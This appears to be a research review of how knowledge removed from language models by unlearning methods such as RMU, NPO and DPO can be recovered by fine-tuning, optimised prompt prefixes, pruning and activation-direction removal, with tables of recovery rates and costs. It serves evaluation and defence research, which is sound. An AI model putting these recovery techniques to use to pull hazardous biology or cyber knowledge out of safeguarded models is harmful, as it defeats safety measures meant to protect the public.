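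A small experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how fine-tuning can restore knowledge that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists. When they retrained it on lists cut off just after "Anthony", the model began to write "Mark" again, although that name appeared nowhere in the retraining data. Unlearning had made both names unlikely without breaking the link between them. After the longest retraining, the model wrote "Mark" in every test if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and never if once.

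### Topic or sentence form?

Yoon and colleagues dispute that recovery depends mainly on the topic of the fine-tuning text. In an earlier benchmark, texts closer to the forgotten subject restored more knowledge, but each run made one pass through its dataset, so larger datasets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the closer texts' advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about Harry.

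A further experiment compared the effects of shared topic and shared question form. The forgotten facts were the full names of ten TOFU authors. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. The second set consistently recovered more of the forgotten names. Neither set recovered any of them from a model that had never learned them, so the names must have come from the unlearned models' weights.

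Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrasing of an answer ("The author's full name is ...") and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. Training on other authors' names restores the phrasing, and the model then produces the forgotten name too. This is persuasive for TOFU, where the questions follow a rigid template. It would also help explain why harmless multiple-choice questions restored knowledge in the DPO and NPO versions of Zephyr. It fits the German result poorly, because German paragraphs look little like English exam questions. Topic and form probably both matter, and their relative importance probably depends on how repetitive the forget set is.

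### Why so little training is enough

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on the forget set and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these directions. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but left more of the changes along minor directions in place.

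A simplified model of training predicts this. After $T$ steps of relearning, the fraction of the change that has been reversed along direction $k$ is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant one, it has reversed only about 2% along the minor one. The derivation assumes that the relearning texts vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, which would explain why related text can work when gibberish fails.

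To test whether the directions matter, Xiao and colleagues modified an unlearning method to ignore the 32 most dominant ones. After relearning, cybersecurity accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 37.6% when the method ignored 32 random directions. The six-point difference supports the account but is modest.

Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation in terms of weights. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is

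$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}=g_i\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the input's activation and $g_i$ measures how the loss responds to the output. If an input is silent on ordinary text, $x_j$ is zero and training on ordinary text can't move the weight. An unlearning method that changed only such weights would survive harmless fine-tuning. Most methods spread their changes over weights that ordinary text also uses, so training on ordinary text can change them back.

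Chen and colleagues found that which weights unlearning changed predicted relearning better than how far the weights had moved from the base model's. They scored models by whether unlearning had changed weights that matter for the forget set while sparing those that matter for the retain set. Across 24 unlearned models, none made with their own method, this score had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the amount relearned, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation for distance was −0.10. But the score separates highly selective changes from diffuse ones better than it ranks the diffuse ones, which include those made by RMU and NPO. All 24 models also came from a single benchmark, TOFU.

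The protection also weakens when the training data includes the forget set, because those texts activate the silent inputs. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, RMU's extraction strength rose from 0.054 to only 0.123 after training on retain data, but to 0.755 after training on retain and forget data together. A model not previously trained on the forget set reached only 0.082 after training on the same mixture.

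## Which probe recovers the most, and at what cost?

A few steps of fine-tuning seem to bring back more than an optimised prefix or a round of pruning does. But unlearning methods remove different amounts of accuracy, so raw scores can mislead. The recovered share corrects for this:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $A$ is accuracy on the same exam. A share of 0% means the probe recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 100% means the model does as well as it did before unlearning. For the optimised prefix on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the share is $(53.9-29.9)/(64.4-29.9)$, or 70%.

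### Several probes on the same three models

Łucki and colleagues ran all their main probes on the same three versions of Zephyr-7B, so the probes' biology scores can be compared fairly directly. The table shows the share each probe recovered.

| Probe | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised prefix | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Set difference pruning | 70% | 31% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 94% | 51% | 81% |
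| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 92% | 66% | 80% |
| Removing activation directions | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 6% | 26% | 56% |

Fine-tuning recovers the most, or nearly the most, on all three models. Removing activation directions did better on the RMU model, but only by 2.3 points of accuracy, which could be chance on an exam of 1,273 questions. The ranking of the weaker probes depends on the unlearning method. The prefix and pruning are about level on RMU and DPO, but on NPO the prefix recovers one and a half times as much as pruning.

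Small differences in this table mean little. Chance can move a score near 54% by about 2.7 points either way, or about eight points of recovered share. That margin doesn't include luck in the search, and two groups that ran nominally the same prompt search on the same RMU weights got scores 17.5 points apart. The results in the prefix row could therefore easily have been better or worse.

The ranking changes again on the cybersecurity exam. On the RMU model, pruning, fine-tuning and direction removal each recover between 93% and 95% of the accuracy lost to unlearning, and the prefix recovers 51%. On the DPO model, fine-tuning recovers 71%, direction removal 37%, the prefix 35% and pruning 1%. But unlearning had removed only about nine points of accuracy from the DPO model, so chance alone could shift its percentages by more than 20 points.

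The logit lens reads a model's answer from an intermediate layer by turning that layer's activations into token probabilities, using the step that the model normally applies only after the last layer. The lens worked about as well as the prefix on the DPO model and hardly at all on the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning removes knowledge from the activations more effectively than refusal training does.

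A probe that only reads a model's activations can fail completely even when the weights still hold nearly all the knowledge. In the base model, the right answers become readable at layer 19. RMU's noise starts at layers 5 to 7, so by layer 19 there is nothing left to read. With the noise removed, the same weights give a recovered share of 101%.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Direction removal deserves a closer look because it changes neither the prompt nor the weights. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, tried it on RMU after working out that the method floods the activations with junk whenever the subject is hazardous. If the junk points in one direction, an evaluator can subtract it. With $\hat{\mathbf r}$ as a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activations are

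$$h'=h-(\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot h)\,\hat{\mathbf r}$$

The dot product measures how far $h$ extends along $\hat{\mathbf r}$, and the subtraction removes that component. This also removes any useful information along $\hat{\mathbf r}$, but a layer of Zephyr has 4,096 dimensions, so losing one usually does little harm.

Łucki and colleagues found the direction by giving the same hazardous questions to the base model and the unlearned model, then taking the difference between their average activations at each layer.

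Łucki and colleagues report that removing one direction throughout the model, as Arditi and Chughtai had done, gives 54.2% on the biology exam, a recovered share of 70%. Removing a separate direction for each layer raises the score to 64.7%, slightly above the base model's. Arditi and Chughtai inferred that RMU has a shallow part that adds junk and a deeper part that keeps some knowledge out of reach even after the junk is gone. Given the higher score, most of what looked like the deeper part was probably junk that the single direction had missed, at least judging by multiple-choice questions.

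Removing the directions at only the three layers that RMU trains was enough for full recovery, and removing them at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. This supports the explanation that pruning worked so well on RMU because a compact block is easier to cut out.

The suppression in NPO and DPO is more spread across layers. Removing a direction at any one layer raised accuracy to no more than about 38%. Removing directions at every layer raised it further, but lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6% and the DPO model's from 49.7% to 46.7%. For the NPO model trained for cybersecurity, MMLU fell to 25.6%, which is chance level. In these models, the directions evidently matter for other tasks too.

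An outsider without the base model can still find usable directions by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. With the better of two kinds of harmless text, the scores were 54.6% for RMU, 49.4% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO. Having the base model therefore helped a lot against RMU but not at all against NPO or DPO. However, the paper reports two DPO scores, 50.7% and 56.1%, for what appears to be the same procedure with the base model. The recovered share would be 62% using the first score and 77% using the second.

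*Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether these directions simply represent refusal, using models from six unlearning methods and variants. Only one model, made with a variant of RMU, had a clean refusal direction, and removing it cut refusals from 98% to zero. For the others, an evaluator has to look for directions tied to the forbidden subject.

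### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Three models are a small sample to generalise from. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sixty-four came from applying eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge and saving each model at eight points during training. The other was a public model.

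Four of the methods are RMU, gradient difference, ELM and TAR. The other four also work on activations:

- RMU+LAT is RMU with extra training against deliberate disturbances of the activations.
- RepNoise trains the activations on harmful text to look like random noise.
- RR (representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking) moves the activations on hazardous subjects at right angles to where they were.
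- PB&J learns projections of the activations that hurt performance on the forget set and change little else.

Five of the eleven attacks change only the input: GCG; its predecessor AutoPrompt; BEAST, a search that needs no gradients; a version of PAIR in which a second model writes one suffix for all questions; and a short text that the researchers wrote by hand. Che and colleagues call the other six model tampering. Two of these add a trained perturbation to the activations, one at the input and one at the fifth layer. Another, Wanda pruning, sets 15% of the weights to zero. The last three fine-tune the model, one on Wikipedia text and two on biology papers.

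To rule out answer-forcing, the researchers used only universal attacks. They set aside 64 questions to develop every attack except fine-tuning.

To choose one model per method, they calculated an unlearning score:

$$S=\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-0.25}$$

$W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, $M$ is the base model and $M'$ is the unlearned model. A perfect method would score 1. RR lost 44 points on WMDP and about 1 point of general ability, for a score of 0.96. TAR lost 42 points on WMDP and 38 points of general ability, for a score of 0.09. Half of $U$ comes from MT-Bench, a test of written answers, on which TAR scored 1.2 out of 10.

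The table shows the model with the highest unlearning score for each method. The recovered shares are approximate because the paper rounds its scores to whole points.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Share, input | Share, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 75% | 71% | | |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 4% | 93% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
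| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 18% | 84% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 3% | 85% |

For five of the eight methods, the best of the five input attacks recovered 5% or less. An evaluator who had run only those attacks on the RR model would have seen its score stay near chance and might well have called the unlearning a success. Tampering raised the same model's score to 66%. Even the gains from input attacks may overstate recovery a little, since the best input attack also added five points to the score of the base model, which had nothing to recover.

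Che and colleagues found fine-tuning especially effective, so the high scores in the tampering column come largely from it. There was no particular reason to expect Wanda pruning to do as well, because it isn't designed to find the weights that block knowledge, and its results are therefore not a test of set difference pruning.

### How hard did the input attacks try?

The prompt searches were short and general-purpose, so the wide gap between the columns does not show that prompts are nearly harmless. Che and colleagues report only 10 to 50 backward passes for GCG, which uses a new gradient for each change to its string, so the search probably made a few dozen changes at most. Against RMU, the search also lacked the redesigned objective that had made it work on Zephyr.

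The best of the five input attacks reached 38% on ELM, but this is probably not the most that prompting could achieve. Jang and colleagues reached 57.3% on an ELM version of Zephyr-7B with fixed filler text and no search. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the base models differ, and the same filler worked less well on three other models.

However, even the enhanced search brought Diamant and colleagues' RMU version of Llama-3-8B to only 28.1%, though general damage to that model could explain part of the failure. Prompts may be less effective against RMU on Llama than on Zephyr. The true gap is probably smaller than the one in the table, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate by how much.

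### How little fine-tuning was enough?

Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning undoes the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, using 128 examples or fewer. But four of the nine fine-tuning runs in their table of settings used 400 examples and between 25 and 50 steps. Some of the scores in the tampering column may come from these longer runs.

The discrepancy matters less than it might because the most striking result comes from the shortest run, a single step on 64 texts from the retain set, which covers general biology and leaves out the hazardous material. That step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One small weight update on texts that shouldn't contain the answers can hardly have taught the models several hundred facts about dangerous biology. Longer runs on the forget set are weaker evidence because they could add information to the model, a problem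 that *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* raises about unlearning tests in general.

### Can fine-tuning give a worst-case estimate?

Testing a model with fine-tuning can be useful even to a developer who serves it only through a website, where users can't change the weights. Che and colleagues draw an analogy with engineering. Builders design a structure to carry several times the load they expect because they can't foresee every load, and a developer can't foresee every prompt. If fine-tuning always recovers at least as much knowledge as any prompt does, its result is a cautious estimate of what prompts might one day recover.

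The researchers compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks on each of the 65 models. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64. They then repeated the test with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the institute's researchers knew how this attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

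The private attack is a better test because the rest of the team couldn't have tuned their methods to it. It also produced five exceptions instead of one, so stronger prompts may produce more. A parallel experiment on nine models trained to refuse provides some evidence of this, since tampering did not generally outperform Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

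Zephyr is also a small counterexample. With chat markers around the questions, Łucki and colleagues got 49.4% accuracy from the NPO model with an optimised prefix and 47.6% by fine-tuning on five samples. The difference could be due to chance, but fine-tuning on five samples clearly didn't give a safe upper limit on recoverable accuracy. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set samples fully restored the accuracy. Whether fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate therefore depends on how much fine-tuning the evaluator does.

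So the estimate is only a useful rule of thumb. A model that resists extensive fine-tuning will probably resist prompts too, but a model whose knowledge can be recovered by fine-tuning may still resist prompts. The RR model may be such a case, or there may be an effective prefix that no one has found yet.

Casper (2025) goes further in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, concluding that safety researchers should prioritise resistance to tampering even for models whose weights stay private. The case for this is good if developers can make a model resistant without ruining it. In these tests, only TAR came close to making a model resistant, and the model trained with it could barely write.

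### What a weaker probe can predict

A probe that recovers little can still be informative. Suppose pruning raises one model's score by two points and another's by six, while an unseen prompt attack raises them by five and fifteen. Pruning underestimates both gains by more than half, but correctly identifies the second model as more vulnerable. Correlation measures this kind of agreement and ignores the size of the gains.

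Across the 65 models, Che and colleagues found that gains from pruning, from fine-tuning on Wikipedia and from disturbing the activations all tended to rise with gains from input attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers recovered more, but its gains were less closely related to those from input attacks. The correlations were weaker for the institute's private attack, though they persisted for pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

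One plausible reason is that neither of these two methods trains the model on biology. Wanda deletes the weights that matter least, and Wikipedia text has little to do with the exam. Both disturb the model generally, and suppression that fails under that kind of disturbance may also fail under an unusual prompt. Fine-tuning on biology papers can rebuild access to the subject, which a prompt can't do in the same way.

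The correlations need some caution because eight models from successive stages of one training run are far from independent. Che and colleagues therefore do not treat their p-values as formal tests. Also, a model saved early in unlearning has lost little knowledge, so no attack can recover much from it, and this alone would make the results of different attacks correlate. They gave less weight to models with low unlearning scores, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

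Three independent patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across the eleven sets of gains. The gains from the input attacks were especially similar, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. An evaluator who has run two of these attacks therefore learns little from a third, but fine-tuning provides different information.

A further test used the results of a few attacks to predict how well the most successful input attack would do, and checked the predictions on unlearning methods that weren't used to fit them. Including tampering attacks in a set of four predictors modestly improved the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering attacks didn't consistently help predict how well the average input attack would do.

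Results on one test were worse at predicting results on another. The UK AI Security Institute has its own test of dangerous biology. Accuracy on it had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy on WMDP, so WMDP scores account for only about 41% of the variation in the institute's scores. Che and colleagues checked whether gains under tampering could predict the remaining variation. Mostly they couldn't, though pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia were again partial exceptions. A model that withstands tampering on WMDP therefore may not withstand it on a different set of dangerous questions.

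### Access and cost

The probes differ in both what they recover and what they require. In the table below, the requirements for the base model and forget set follow Łucki and colleagues for the probes they used. The numbers of forward and backward passes come from Che and colleagues, except where the method itself fixes them. A forward pass runs text through the model, and a backward pass computes gradients.

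| Probe | Access to the unlearned model | Base model | Forget set | Passes to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | Gradients | Not needed | Not needed | 5,120–25,600 forward, 10–50 backward |
| Enhanced GCG | Gradients and activations | Needed, or a substitute | Not needed | Many, as for plain GCG |
| BEAST | Token probabilities | Not needed | Not needed | 630 forward |
| Adapted PAIR | Answers only | Not needed | Not needed | 1,920 forward |
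| Direction removal | Read and change activations | Helps against RMU | Helps | One forward per text and model |
| Set difference pruning | Gradients, change weights | Not needed | Helps | One forward and one backward per text |
| Wanda pruning | Activations, change weights | Not needed | Not needed | 224 forward |
| Fine-tuning | Change weights | Not needed | Helps | 1–16 of each, or up to 50 by the settings table |

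GCG took hundreds or thousands of times as many forward passes as fine-tuning and recovered far less. Counting passes somewhat understates the computing fine-tuning needs, because one of its passes can cover a batch of 64 long texts, which takes more computing than running one exam question. Wanda's 224 may not count passes in the ordinary sense, since it equals the number of weight matrices in the model's layers, seven in each of 32. Che and colleagues warn that passes don't translate neatly into computing time. Even so, fine-tuning takes little computing by any measure, and it needs no insight into how the unlearning works.

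Probes can also damage a model's general ability. After fine-tuning on five samples, the MMLU scores of the three biology models in Łucki and colleagues' tests rose by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. The exception was a DPO model trained for cybersecurity, whose MMLU score in the chat format fell from 51.8% to 37.2%. Direction removal lowered the NPO biology model's score by another 6.5 points, as much as unlearning had.

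Prompt search seems to recover little for the resources it needs, but its results are easier to use. A universal prefix works on the developer's own copy of the model, whereas fine-tuning or pruning produces new weights that whoever made them has to run or pass on. Fine-tuning is the strongest probe in the table and needs the fewest resources, but users without the weights can apply it only if a company lets them fine-tune the model and doesn't successfully repeat the unlearning afterwards.

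Much of the uncertainty in these comparisons arises because research groups run the same kind of probe with very different amounts of effort. Prompt searches range from a few dozen steps to thousands, and fine-tuning sets from five texts to 400. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to standardise tampering tests with a shared collection of attacks and defences and common measures of safety and general ability. However, its safety measures focus on whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a model can comply while getting the virology wrong. To compare fairly how much knowledge each probe recovers, evaluators would have to give every probe the same computing budget on the same unlearned models and score the answers on an exam such as WMDP.

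## Does a recovered answer prove that the model still held the knowledge?

When a probe gets a right answer from an unlearned model, the answer may have come from either the model or the probe. This is clearest when the prompt contains the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts about dangerous biology. They then tested the models on 1,000 questions that a chatbot had written from the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well on a subject they had hardly encountered in training.

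Even a model that had never read about viruses would fail some published standards for unlearning. Diamant and colleagues hold that if a model has truly unlearned something, no method should be able to recover it, and Rybak and colleagues hold that no rewording should reliably bring it out.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that a probe can supply the knowledge it appears to find, which they call information injection. They argue that both optimised prefixes and fine-tuning can do this, so a recovered answer doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

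### How many answers could a prefix hold?

Their main example is the universal prefix that raised the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 29.9% to 53.9% on the biology exam. Zephyr chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so a token can carry about 15 bits of information, while an answer letter takes two. Feng and colleagues round the exam to 1,300 questions and the score to 55%, and compare the two totals:

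$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\qquad\qquad 1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1{,}430$$

The researchers compare the capacity of a 100-token prefix with the number of bits needed to specify all the correct answers. Since the prefix has room for all the answers, they say it is unclear whether it reactivated old knowledge or introduced new knowledge.

The second figure is too high, because it charges two bits for every right answer, including those the model would get by guessing. A better estimate for a score of $a$ on $n$ four-option questions is

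$$n\left[a\log_2\frac{a}{0.25}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{0.75}\right]$$

which gives about 350 bits for 53.9% on 1,273 questions. To see why, imagine filling in answer sheets at random. About one sheet in $2^{350}$ would score that well, so it takes about 350 bits to pick one out. This is a rough calculation and not a published result, but it makes the prefix's capacity more than four times what it needs.

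Capacity limits only what a prefix could contain, though. Even if a prefix has room for all the answers, optimisation can't put them there without access to them.

### What the search had to work with

Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on six exam questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. If those 12 bits were the optimisation's only source of information, it could not have put hundreds of answers into the prefix.

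The search also had access to the base model, which can answer most of the questions correctly. For each prompt, it used 35 tokens of the base model's output, ten as the target text and 25 for matching activations. The activations are thousands of numbers per token, so no simple count limits what they could reveal. But the search used them only from the base model's processing of those six questions and their answers. For the RMU model, it also compared activations only at layers 5 to 7, well before layer 19, where the right answers become readable in the base model. It is hard to see how this could have passed on the answers to hundreds of other questions.

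Choosing the prefix could also add information. Łucki and colleagues compared 24 prefixes for the RMU model in a separate analysis. Choosing which one to report by its exam score would have added less than five bits. The score of a model that only guesses varies by about 1.2 points between attempts, so the best of 24 attempts would gain about 2.4 points and the best of a million about six, whereas the actual gain was 24 points.

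These estimates, which come from neither paper, make it very unlikely that the prefix contained the answer key. But they assume that the right answers follow no pattern, and the right answers on this exam do follow one.

### How well can an ignorant model do?

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They also found that three large models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the questions. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20.

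A prefix therefore doesn't need to contain any answers to raise the score. It could get the model to compare the options sensibly again, which takes far fewer than 350 bits and no information about virology. Twelve bits might be enough to make the model favour a simple rule such as "choose the longest option", and it may already have picked up such rules in ordinary training.

The filtered models show how well a model can do with such habits. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which amounted to about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter differed only in a short final stage, when a second model reviewed the flagged documents and restored some of them.

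| Training data | All questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | Answer text scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The last column covers 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on these questions, which suggests that they knew very little of the material, but they scored about 40% on the ordinary exam.

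The baseline for a model of this kind that lacks the knowledge is therefore about 40%, rather than 25%. The unlearned versions of Zephyr scored 28% to 30%, so unlearning must have suppressed exam technique as well as knowledge. A probe could add ten points by restoring the technique alone.

Some of the recoveries are therefore weaker evidence that the model still held the knowledge. Pruning raised the NPO model to 40.4%, which a model without the knowledge could match. With a prefix it scored 46.0%, no better than always choosing the longest option. The RMU model's 53.9% with a prefix is harder to explain without retained knowledge, and its 61.6% after fine-tuning on ten harmless texts is harder still. Measured from a baseline of 40%, the prefix closed 57% of the RMU model's gap to the base model, less than the recovered share of 70%.

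The baseline is only approximate for Zephyr, which is stronger than these models. Zephyr scored 64.4% before unlearning, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered model, so a version of Zephyr that knew no virology might also score above 40%. The three large models scored above 50% without seeing the questions, though they probably used some knowledge of biology.

### A prefix from a model that had memorised the exam

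Feng and colleagues also tried to show injection directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology exam until it had memorised it, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on the fine-tuned model. When they added this prefix to every question they gave the ordinary Llama model, which had not trained on the exam, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They concluded that prompt optimisation can inject forget-set knowledge.

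The gain is much too large to be chance, but the prefix may not have injected knowledge. The memorised model had the entire answer key in its weights, but the search used it on only seven questions, whose answers contain 14 bits of information. The prefix may instead have made the ordinary model better at comparing options or at using what it already knew about biology. A model this small could easily have been underperforming in the exam's format.

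A comparison prefix optimised in the same way on the ordinary model would help to separate these explanations, but Feng and colleagues don't describe one. Having the model memorise a scrambled answer key would be even better. If the resulting prefix helped the ordinary model just as much, the help could not have come from the memorised answers.

The experiment does show that a prefix can add 14 points to the score of a model that has unlearned nothing. Part of an unlearned model's gain could therefore be what any model would gain from a good prompt. Łucki and colleagues don't report a score for the base version of Zephyr with a prefix, so it is unknown how large this part is. Che and colleagues' best universal prompt added five points to the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

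### Letter scoring and text scoring

Letter scoring shows the model all four options, and so makes the shortcuts available. One kind of text scoring removes them by leaving the options out of the prompt. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the highest average per token:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a\mid q)$$

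where $q$ is the question and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long.

With enhanced GCG, Feng and colleagues report 53.9% accuracy when they scored the letter of the answer, but 26.3% when they judged its text. They suggest that the optimised prefix may improve multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the information is present. Fine-tuning similarly restored the base model's accuracy by letter but not by text, especially for NPO.

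The meaning of the 26.3% score depends on how it was calculated. If the four answers were ranked by probability, as in the paper's formula, 26.3% is no better than guessing. But the paper also describes the score as a check of the model's open-ended writing, where guessing would score close to zero and 26.3% would be a substantial recovery. The first reading is more likely, because the paper reports that the prefix brought little improvement.

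Even on that reading, the low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Text scores are low even for models that have unlearned nothing. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.4% by letter but 46.3% by text, so a fair baseline for Zephyr's text score is probably also well below 64.4%. The search had also optimised the prefix for prompts that listed the options, and prefixes can lose 20 points from a change of chat format alone. Finally, scoring an answer's text requires the model to process words such as "virulence", which set off RMU's noise, whereas a letter does not.

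A high letter score can overstate what a model knows. A high text score would be the most convincing evidence of knowledge, because the model has to favour the right words without the shortcuts, but a low text score can understate what it knows.

### Could a choice of deletions contain the answers?

The same reasoning applies to pruning, which has a vastly larger capacity. The number of bits needed to specify the 0.9% of seven billion weights that Łucki and colleagues deleted from the RMU model is

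$$7\times10^9\times\big[-0.009\log_2 0.009-0.991\log_2 0.991\big]\approx 5.2\times10^8$$

or roughly half a billion, over a million times more than the exam requires. This is again a rough calculation of what a choice could contain.

Deleting weights can make a model answer correctly even if it lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose a model has no knowledge of the answer to a multiple-choice question, and four equal weights push it towards A, B, C and D. Someone with the answer key could delete the three weights that push towards wrong answers, and the model would then choose the right one. With enough weights to choose from, the same could be done for every question.

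Unlike the prefix, set difference pruning also used a source of answers, since it scored the weights on the forget set, which includes the papers the exam is based on. The strength of the evidence that the model retained the knowledge therefore depends on how much of those papers' content the scores could have passed on.

SNIP scores could probably pass on very little of the answers in the forget set, because they ignore the sign of a weight's effect. Suppose the forget set contains the imaginary model's question with its right answer, B. The model gives each letter a probability of 25%, so the gradient is −0.75 for B and +0.25 for each of the others. Without the signs, B has the highest score, so the method would delete B's weight first and make the model less likely to answer correctly. A real network is far more complicated, but the example shows why unsigned scores are a poor way to pass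 on answers, even when the papers contain them.

The choice of how many weights to delete could add a little more. If Łucki and colleagues had tried 100 settings and kept the one with the best exam score, their choice would have conveyed less than seven bits of information and raised the score by about three points through luck. The RMU model's biology score rose by 24 points, so most of the gain needs another explanation. Restored exam technique could account for part of it, and retained knowledge is the most likely source of the rest.

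The obvious check is to score the weights on some of the papers and test the model on questions from the others. Outsiders can't do this exactly, because Li and colleagues didn't publish which question came from which paper. But they could drop the papers on one topic and see whether accuracy on that topic still returned.

### Gains on facts that no one had taught the model

Fine-tuning could supply answers even when the training texts don't contain them, if the exam's questions have something in common. Feng and colleagues tested this with the fictitious authors in TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 authors, and used Phi-1.5, which could not have known any of the facts because it was released before TOFU existed. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on questions it had not trained on.

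This gain did not come from recovered knowledge, so a similar gain in an unlearned model would not show that knowledge had survived. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in TOFU. Phi-1.5 may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or to tell right options from wrong ones by their style. Feng and colleagues say the training and test questions are about different people, but with ten questions per author, a random split would put many authors in both sets. Facts about an author's country could then help with questions about the same author's books.

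The effect was much smaller in a related test on hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice practice documents, after removing any that their filter flagged. Its accuracy on the 868 harder questions rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered model improved by about the same amount. Both models had less to gain from practice because they had already seen many such questions in training and the easiest shortcuts don't work on the 868 questions. Still, the result suggests that exam practice alone wouldn't produce the gains of 20 or 30 points that relearning has produced in unlearned models.

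Held-out questions are a good safeguard only if the training questions reveal nothing about them. An early version of Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment didn't meet this condition, because the same name sometimes appeared more than once with different birthdays. Retraining recovered the held-out birthdays after all three unlearning methods. After a reviewer asked about the duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why a second, different birthday for the same name would help so much, which is a good reason to run a control instead of relying on an argument that the facts are independent.

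WMDP has duplicates too. Deeb and Roger found repeated cybersecurity questions, as well as groups of questions that share a template and test the same skill. A random split of the original WMDP questions could therefore put nearly identical questions in both the training and test sets.

Deeb and Roger's control model, which had never seen the birthdays, scored up to 31.2%. That is about six points above chance, but the gap may come entirely from picking the best score. They tried six learning rates and kept the best of six rounds of training, with only 157 test questions in each run. If a model guessed on a test that short, the best of 36 scores would be around 30%. Running the control in the same way as the main experiment reveals this bias, so an evaluator can allow for it.

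Xiao and colleagues still use held-out accuracy after relearning as their measure of recovered knowledge. They prefer it to the gain in accuracy, which depends on how far unlearning had lowered the score. To compare two methods fairly, they also pick saved models that had nearly the same accuracy before relearning.

### Stating an information budget

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a probe may add. They admit that their own measures of it are rough. Counting the bits in a string, for example, measures how much information it could contain but not what it does contain, so a budget should also list the sources that the probe had access to. The table gives estimated bit counts and sources for several probes.

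| Probe | Capacity | Sources of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 fixed rewordings | 4 bits | Exam scores, if used to choose |
| Universal prefix of 100 tokens | 1,500 bits | Six exam answers, and the base model's response to those questions |
| Best of 4,220 prompts for each question | 12 bits per question | The whole answer key |
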